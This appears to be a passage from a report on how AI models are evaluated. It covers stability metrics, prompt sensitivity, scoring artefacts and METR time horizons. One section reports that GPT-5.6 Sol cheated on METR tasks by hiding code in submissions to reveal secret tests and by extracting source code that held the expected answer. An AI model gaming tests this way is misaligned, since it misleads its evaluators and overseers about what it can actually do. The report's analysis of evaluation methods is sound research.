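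Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average entropy of 0.06 nats, equivalent to 1.06 equally common positions per question. Each model took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Models fine-tuned on narrow and often harmful data had average entropies up to 0.85 nats higher. When asked 20 times to describe itself, GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, while a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities.

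Graham and colleagues also report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend to error-incoherence when applied to Hägele and colleagues' data. Both trends can hold, because a larger model can give more consistent answers overall while variance makes up a larger share of its remaining errors. So "larger models are less coherent" is a poor summary of those data. Graham and colleagues attribute that general claim to Hägele and colleagues, who say only that larger models are more incoherent in several settings.

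The new test doesn't refute the finding on reasoning length, because it uses short questions rather than long tasks with many actions. Graham and colleagues also designed it to flag only glaring contradictions, so a low score does not establish that a model is coherent. The test may not fully separate incoherence from lost ability, since the two least coherent fine-tuned models also scored 20 and 16 percentage points lower on GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems.

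## Stability across prompts and repeated runs

Error-incoherence describes how a model's errors vary, but people who rely on a model often just want to know whether it would succeed again on the same task, and whether it would still succeed if they worded the request differently. Researchers call this stability, consistency, robustness or reliability, and compute it in at least four ways.

### Four measures of stability

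- Agreement between runs is the chance that two attempts at the same task have the same outcome.
- Prompt spread is the gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy over a set of prompts with the same meaning.
- Worst-prompt accuracy is the lowest accuracy in that set.
- All-k success is the share of tasks that a model solves in every one of k runs.

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced all-k success under the name pass^k. (The similar-looking pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k runs.) If a model succeeds in c of n runs at a task, the estimate for that task is

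pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With eight successes in ten runs, for example, pass^2 is 28/45, or 0.62.

The invented example below compares two agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. With the original wording, both agents solve 80% of tasks on average. The variable agent has an 80% chance of solving any task, however the user words it. The fixed agent solves the same 80% of tasks on every run and fails the rest, but its accuracy falls to 75% and 60% under two other wordings.

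| Measure | Variable agent | Fixed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, original wording | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two runs | 68% | 100% |
| Success in all eight runs | 17% | 80% |
| Success in at least one of eight runs | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| Prompt spread | 0 points | 20 points |
| Worst-prompt accuracy | 80% | 60% |

The 17% is 0.8⁸. The fixed agent looks more stable by agreement and all-k success, but less stable by prompt spread and worst-prompt accuracy. A programmer who can test each result and try again would do better with the variable agent, which solves nearly every task within eight attempts. A company whose agent issues refunds can't easily take them back, so it would probably prefer the fixed agent if the company controls the wording of the requests.

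High agreement across runs, like low entropy, can come from consistent failure. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents do office work in business software, Qwen scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another, while Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs. All-k success, the share of tasks an agent completes in every one of k runs, doesn't reward consistent failure. But it can't exceed average success, so it measures ability as well as stability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses average success to measure capability and all-k success to measure reliability, so a gain in capability will often raise the reliability score too.

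Worst-prompt accuracy is meant as a lower bound on performance. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) tested reworded versions of individual queries and found that Llama-2-70B-chat's worst performance was 9.38%, 45.48 points below its best. Testing more wordings can lower the minimum but never raise it. If the researcher picks the worst wording separately for each question, variation between runs can also lower the figure. The variable agent would pass all three wordings of a task only 51% of the time (0.8³), even though wording has no effect on it.

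### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts. They used rules to generate equivalent formats with different separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering, then tested LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats per task. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and with LLaMA-2-13B it reached 76 points on one task. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions.

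The format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under a different format. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Which formats worked better also depended on the model. A format that beat another on LLaMA-2-7B also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

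These figures come from a scoring rule that takes the valid option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Sclar and colleagues also tried exact prefix matching, which gives credit only if the generated text begins with the expected answer. The median spread then rose to 12 to 28 points, depending on the model, partly because the models often generated invalid options. On one task, the better format depended on the scoring rule. Removing two colons from the prompt raised accuracy from 4% to 83% under the probability rule but lowered it from 61% to 33% under prefix matching.

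Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring rather than the models. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three proprietary models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates differed in instruction wording, option labels and how they asked for an answer. The researchers scored the results with the usual automatic rules, then had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each response meant the same as the reference answer.

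On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which must be a mistake, because 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3 points.)

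Model rankings became more stable too. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Usual scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Four open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Four open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 and three proprietary models | 0.59 | 0.87 |
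| MATH | All seven models | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The usual scoring for MATH already checked whether two expressions were mathematically equivalent, so a well-designed rule can be as stable as a judge. On GPQA, the ranking was still unstable with the judge. With only four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so small differences between closely matched models could explain much of this instability.

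For the multiple-choice questions, the usual scoring compared the probabilities of the options, whereas the judge read an answer that the model had written. The experiment therefore changed how the researchers obtained the answer as well as how they marked it, so "rigid answer matching" is not quite the right explanation for these results. The experiment is still good evidence that the large swings on ARC-Challenge did not reflect changes in what the models would have told a user.

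For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions. The answers to 73% of the questions were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. This share ranged from 52% on GPQA to 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal effect on correctness, but this is too strong for GPQA, where the answers to nearly half the questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. The average can stay steady while individual answers change, as with the judge's verdicts in Yorke's experiment.

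Scoring errors don't affect all models equally, so they can also distort a comparison made with a single prompt. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often pattern matching failed to find an answer in a model's response. On ARC-Challenge, it failed on 97.6% of responses from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM and 0.0% of those from the 9-billion-parameter version. On MMLU-Pro, the failure rate was 47.4% for a small Llama 3 model and 1.3% for the largest Gemma 3 model.

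An LLM judge is also sensitive to the wording of its own prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used five wordings of the judge's instructions to rank four models on reading-comprehension questions. The average agreement between rankings was τ = 0.18, and Qwen3p6-Plus placed anywhere from first to fourth. Each ranking used 100 answers, so chance may have contributed to the differences, and rankings on other tasks were more stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested ten questions with 20 trials per prompt and found that rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict on several of them. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge when they switched the judge to GPT-4o-mini, but they didn't vary the judge's instructions in that check.

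Later work suggests that some of the sensitivity comes from the models themselves. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that frontier models and smaller open models had similar kinds of sensitivity. *FormInv* (2026) reworded mathematics problems and found that the most robust model depended on the kind of rewording. When the rewording changed the order of a comparison, GPT-4o had no failures, while Claude Sonnet failed on 16.7% of items and placed seventh of nine models. When the rewording spelled out a definition, Sonnet failed on 6.0% and placed third, while GPT-4o failed on 10.0% and placed seventh. Some kinds of rewording were tested on only about 25 items, so the exact ranks are uncertain.

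*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports a model's worst, published and best accuracy over a set of equivalent wordings. These figures are more informative than a single score, provided that the scoring method counts correct answers as correct in every format.

### Variation from the test setup

A test has other parts besides its prompts and scoring rules, including the software that runs the questions and the company that hosts the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the model developers, examines these parts in *Why benchmarking is hard*.

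It compared four software libraries that administer GPQA-Diamond and found different instructions and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When it ran gpt-oss, one of OpenAI's open models, with different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so these differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by a similar amount when the setup stayed the same. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported the same range without this qualification, so the range looks like an effect of the configuration.

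The scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions, has a much larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A difference in scaffolds alone could easily reverse the ranking of two models. Using one scaffold for every model makes the comparison fairer but may understate what a model can do with a scaffold designed for it.

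Epoch AI found that the company hosting an open model can matter even more. On GPQA-Diamond, GLM-4.6 scored about 80% through some providers and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder. Some providers limited the number of requests, cut answers short or returned nothing. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, which it normally doesn't do for its published scores. Much of the gap therefore measures the quality of the service, which is useful to someone choosing a provider but is little evidence of whether GLM-4.6 can answer science questions. In another case, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

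Agent benchmarks can also vary the input between runs. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and its messages differ each time. Success in all k runs therefore measures whether an agent can handle different conversations about the same request, which is harder than handling identical input repeatedly.

Scores vary between runs even when the setup is identical, so one run gives a noisy estimate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, covering three models and two scaffolds. The average score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for this benchmark in which detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs and a one-point gain about 36. Many published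 improvements are about this size.

More runs reduce this noise but can't show whether one agent is better in general or only on the chosen tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends variance component analysis, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the agents, the tasks and particular combinations of the two.

### Reliability as several metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divided agent reliability into 12 metrics under four headings:

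- Consistency covers an agent's outcomes, the actions it takes, their order, and the resources it uses.
- Robustness is the share of accuracy that remains after rewording the prompt, injecting tool faults or changing data formats.
- Predictability covers the calibration, AUROC and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks its rules and how severe the violations are.

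They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times.

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An earlier preprint stated the calculation incorrectly. The variable agent scores 0.36 and the fixed agent scores 1. With only five runs, the variable agent's expected score rises to 0.49 while the fixed agent's stays at 1, so small samples make agents look more alike.

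Rabanser and colleagues intended the metrics to be independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency partly depends on it. An agent with an average success rate of 95% can't score below 0.81, while one with 50% can score anything from 0 to 1. An agent that always fails scores 1, so its score may fall as it starts to solve some of the tasks. This could explain part of the apparent lag between reliability and accuracy.

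Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while the overall reliability score improved only a little, especially on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. AUROC generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and got worse in some of the newest models. Most models handled tool faults and changed data formats well, but their robustness to reworded prompts varied widely. On τ-bench, rewording reduced most frontier models' accuracy only slightly, while on GAIA it caused large drops for several models. Across repeated runs, agents were more consistent in which types of action they chose than in the order they took them.

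The link with accuracy was also weaker on GAIA than on τ-bench. This is some evidence that the metrics contain information that accuracy doesn't, but not that they all measure one thing called reliability. Rabanser and colleagues leave open how the four headings interact. Their overall score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so a different weighting could change the trend or the ranking. They exclude safety because an average could hide rare but severe failures. They measure predictability with the Brier score, which depends partly on accuracy.

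Errors in the test also affected these metrics. An earlier audit found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and removing those tasks improved predictability for almost every agent. An agent that is confident in a correct solution looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing the tasks did not reliably improve consistency or robustness.

Average success and all-k success can rank agents differently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success (58.31%) but second on success in all 20 runs (46.89%), close behind Claude Opus 5 (47.53%). Astra resembles the fixed agent, since about four fifths of its successes came from tasks it solved every time. Kimi-K3 is closer to the variable agent, since it solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time.

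Studies disagree about whether larger models are more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 467 tasks five times each and compared each model's average success rate with the share of tasks it completed in all five runs. The second figure was 26.3 points lower for the small gpt-5.4-mini, but only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower for frontier models.

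The choice of metric may explain part of this disagreement. Suppose a small model always solves 20 tasks out of 100 and always fails the rest, while a large one always solves 50 and has an even chance on the others. The small model has higher outcome consistency (1 against 0.5) but a lower all-five success rate (20% against 52%). This can't be the whole explanation, because the small models in *APIFlow-Bench* also had a larger drop from average to all-five success, and the small model in this example has no drop. The tasks probably matter too, since a model that can't solve most tasks will get the same result on them in every run.

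The conclusion about tool faults also depends on the metric. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 0.2 and compared average accuracy, which hardly changed for most models. *Claw-Eval* (2026) raised the probability of a fault from 0 to 0.6 and ran each task three times. The share of tasks that agents solved at least once hardly changed, but the share they solved all three times fell sharply. Gemini 3.1 Pro started with a higher score than GLM-5-Turbo, but its score fell by nearly twice as much.

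## Task length as a measure of capability

A success rate doesn't show how hard the tasks were, so 60% on one benchmark may be a better result than 80% on another. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research group, therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled humans. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it is estimated to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Forecasters of AI progress now rely heavily on METR's chart of this growth.

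### From timed tasks to a horizon

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking the task. The current set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks ranging from one second to more than 20 hours.

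The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Some tasks are similar to each other, so METR groups them into families and gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. A family of nine tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rates:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

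Here t is the length of the task in human time, and METR chooses h and b to fit the model's results. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b describes how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

Horizon at p = h / 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / b)

(METR uses natural logarithms of task length, which makes its slopes about 1.44 times as large as b but gives the same horizons.)

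### Success rates of 50% and 80%

Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.4, while model B has a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 0.8. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. Dividing this by a model's slope gives the number of doublings between its 80% and 50% horizons, which is 3.47 for A and 1.73 for B. B therefore has the longer 80% horizon, at about 54 minutes compared with 22 minutes for A, even though its 50% horizon is shorter.

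| Length of task | A's chance of success | B's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 83% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 69% | 78% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 42% |
| 16 hours | 31% | 13% |

The curves cross at about 2 hours 15 minutes. B is the better choice for shorter tasks and A for longer ones, which a single horizon can't show.

Real models have gaps this large. In a March post about its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and the figures in the post imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two horizons correspond to a slope of 0.41, nearly the same as A's.

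Differences in slope between models may be partly noise, though. METR tested several versions of its curve by predicting results on task families it had left out of the fit. The most accurate version gave every model the same slope. Curves with the same slope never cross, so under that version the 50% and 80% horizons always rank models in the same order.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 50% standard is a low bar and that a chart based on it does not address reliability. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That supports using either one to follow the trend, but someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a four-hour job needs to know its success rate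 on four-hour tasks.

At a model's 50% horizon, much of the variation in success is between tasks of similar length, not between runs of the same task. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of succeeding on every task of that length.

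### How easy tasks affect long horizons

Under the logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task. Real models occasionally do, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. For a model that succeeds on most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so failures on easy tasks can lengthen the 50% horizon.

METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. It is awkward for a measure of capability to fall when results improve, and the problem affects the best models most because the tasks constrain the far end of their curves so little.

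The error that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect. METR's software included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR then tried other reasonable curves, including some that allow for a small failure rate on even the easiest tasks. For recent models, these curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

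A poor fit can also make the estimated horizon too short. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but none lasting two to four. The fitted curve put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though it succeeded on most of the one-to-two-hour tasks. Very few tasks in the original set lasted between one and four hours, so a handful of failures had a large influence on the curve.

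### Uncertain tasks and uncertain lengths

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. To account for this in its confidence intervals, it repeatedly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of the limit of its ability. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

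Five tasks account for much of Opus 4.6's lead. When METR used only the tasks it had kept private, the model's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from removing five public tasks taken from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on public tasks, which could have explained the drop, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks the model is just very good at this kind of optimisation problem. If so, its horizon depends on how many such problems the test includes.

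The human times are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. The task is from HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the tasks.

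Correcting for these errors can move the horizon in either direction. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. METR simulated extra noise in the task lengths, measured how much it raised the horizon, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. But METR ignores the times of people who tried a task and failed, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

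### Doubling times

The growth rate is more robust than any one horizon. ErnestScribbler treated the human times in several different ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, even though a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, which could happen if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more of METR's data.

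The doubling time does depend on the starting date. When METR (2026) introduced the current set of tasks in January, it reported these estimates:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A two-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 7 hours at the slowest rate and 34 hours at the fastest. The shorter doubling times may reflect a real acceleration, but they come from fewer models and depend more on the recent horizons, which are the least certain. They were also calculated before the March correction, which lowered those horizons and so probably lengthens the doubling times slightly. The estimates also depend on the task set. With the previous set, METR had estimated a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

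A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' results and compared it with the time the task takes humans. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. According to Lee, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023 and o1 reached about 40 minutes at the end of 2024, so some of the growth in that period may have been relatively easy to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian's horizons also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

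Researchers had already argued about whether a metric could create the shape of a trend, in a dispute over "emergent" abilities that began with a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the sudden jumps came from the scoring. Under exact match, GPT-3 models' arithmetic scores stayed near zero and then rose sharply as the models got larger, as in the earlier example of a task with ten steps. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted how many symbols in the answer were wrong, the same models improved smoothly. Wei replied that users want the correct sum, not one with most of the right digits. Du and colleagues later found that, even with smooth scoring, performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's training loss (its error in predicting text) fell below a threshold.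 The scoring rule explains many of the reported jumps, but researchers still disagree about whether it explains all of them.

### How to score a model that cheats

The scoring rule can also change the horizon. The largest published example involves GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

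| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This suits someone who wants to know how often the model will do a job as instructed, but it may underestimate ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out those attempts seems fairer, but it removes all the data for several of the long tasks and could overestimate ability if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve. Counting cheating as success gives the highest figure, but that figure includes the ability to fool the scoring program, which few people would consider part of completing a long task.

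METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so the horizon would depend on the test's design even if the scoring rule were fixed.

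### Human time and the difficulty of real work

A model's "time horizon" refers to an amount of human labour, although the name suggests how long the model can work alone. An agent that succeeds at a task that takes a person two hours typically finishes in a fraction of that time. One of the original paper's main authors explained this in a January note on common misreadings, and also warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026).

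Human time is a limited measure even of difficulty. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but called the use of human time a flawed premise. Marcus later gave the example of watching a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discussing its plot. A 16-hour horizon on software tasks is no evidence that a model can do this. METR largely agrees. Its March post describes human time as a very imperfect proxy for how difficult a task is for a model, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

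In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He relies partly on differences between the benchmark's tasks and real work that METR had itself listed. For example, every task can be scored automatically, none requires working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed too few people and drew them from a biased sample. METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Their competence does not answer the objection that they are few and unrepresentative.

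The people whose completion times are used to measure task length also lack context. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors because they have never seen the project before. Someone who works on it every day might finish far sooner. As METR notes, an eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't correspond to an experienced employee's working day.

These objections are good reasons not to treat the horizon as a forecast of automation, but Witkin's conclusion goes too far. A summary of METR's (2026) risk assessments at AI companies found that agents were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. These were projects where progress is easy to check, such as reimplementing a program or finding security flaws. Agents did significantly worse when the work required strategic judgment or anticipating an adversary. The horizon therefore seems to measure a real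 capability for self-contained technical work, but it is a much weaker measure of capability for work in general.

### Other domains and real projects

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for activities outside METR's own tasks, such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. The horizons differed widely between domains, but most also grew roughly exponentially. This supports the general trend more than the specific horizon lengths in hours, and some of the data were weaker than METR's own. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

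OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks that its researchers gave them. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. A gap that wide suggests that the time a person would need is only part of what makes a task difficult, though some types of work may involve longer tasks than others.

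A rough way to see how much the chosen success rate can affect a trend is to place each pair of OpenAI's results at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and draw METR's curve through them.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, within the range of METR's estimates, but the 80% horizon hardly grows. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data, so the exact values mean little. The mix of tasks may also have changed as researchers learned what to delegate.

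In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam emphasises the 80% horizon, which he puts at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI on real tasks. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. He calculates that the horizons projected from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. But those projections are extrapolated from a general capability index, not measured by METR. Part of the gap also comes from whose working time is counted. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, that alone could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. His evidence is therefore strong against reading benchmark hours as hours of an AI researcher's work, but weaker against METR's measurements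 themselves.

METR has also tried replacing time with money. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, a figure it considers very uncertain. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. Unlike a pass-or-fail task, this metric measures partial progress, but so far it covers only one project.

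Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the latest version of the time horizon chart in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's review of abilities that could speed up AI research. This version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

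## Named abilities and general capability scores

METR's time horizon covers mainly technical tasks, but many benchmarks are named for something broader, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. A law firm might choose a model by its reasoning score, and a regulator might check its bias score. Both assume that benchmarks with the same label measure much the same thing and that benchmarks with different labels don't. Some researchers ignore the labels and combine dozens of benchmarks into one score for general capability. It is hard to justify both separate labels and a single score with the same data, because a single score works best when every benchmark ranks the models alike, in which case separate labels add very little.

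### Comparing benchmarks by their labels

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Meera Desai and colleagues tested the labels by running 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. The open models had between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters. The team grouped the benchmarks into concepts based on what each benchmark's own paper claimed it measured. There were 17 capability benchmarks under four concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and 39 safety benchmarks under seven (refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal of harmless ones, detection of unsafe text, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias).

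They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings looked unreliable. On four of these, the best model barely beat the median one. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM, a large public collection of benchmark results, because of formatting. On bAbI, for example, the instructions were to answer in a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

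For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated the rank correlation between their rankings of the models. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct, two reasoning benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with a knowledge benchmark. This is Campbell and Fiske's comparison, applied to benchmarks that nobody designed as a matching set.

The capability labels failed this test. Excluding summarisation, the average correlation between benchmarks was the same to two decimal places whether or not they shared a label. Summarisation was an exception, but it had only two benchmarks, and both used a word-overlap score that no other benchmark used, so the shared scoring method could explain the difference.

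### One latent trait or two

A ranking reduces each benchmark to one number per model, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual questions with item response theory. Educational testers use this family of statistical models to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. The simplest version is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's latent trait and b is the difficulty of the question. The chance of success is 50% when the two are equal and 73% when θ is one unit higher. Average accuracy, by contrast, treats every question as equally informative, as *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) notes.

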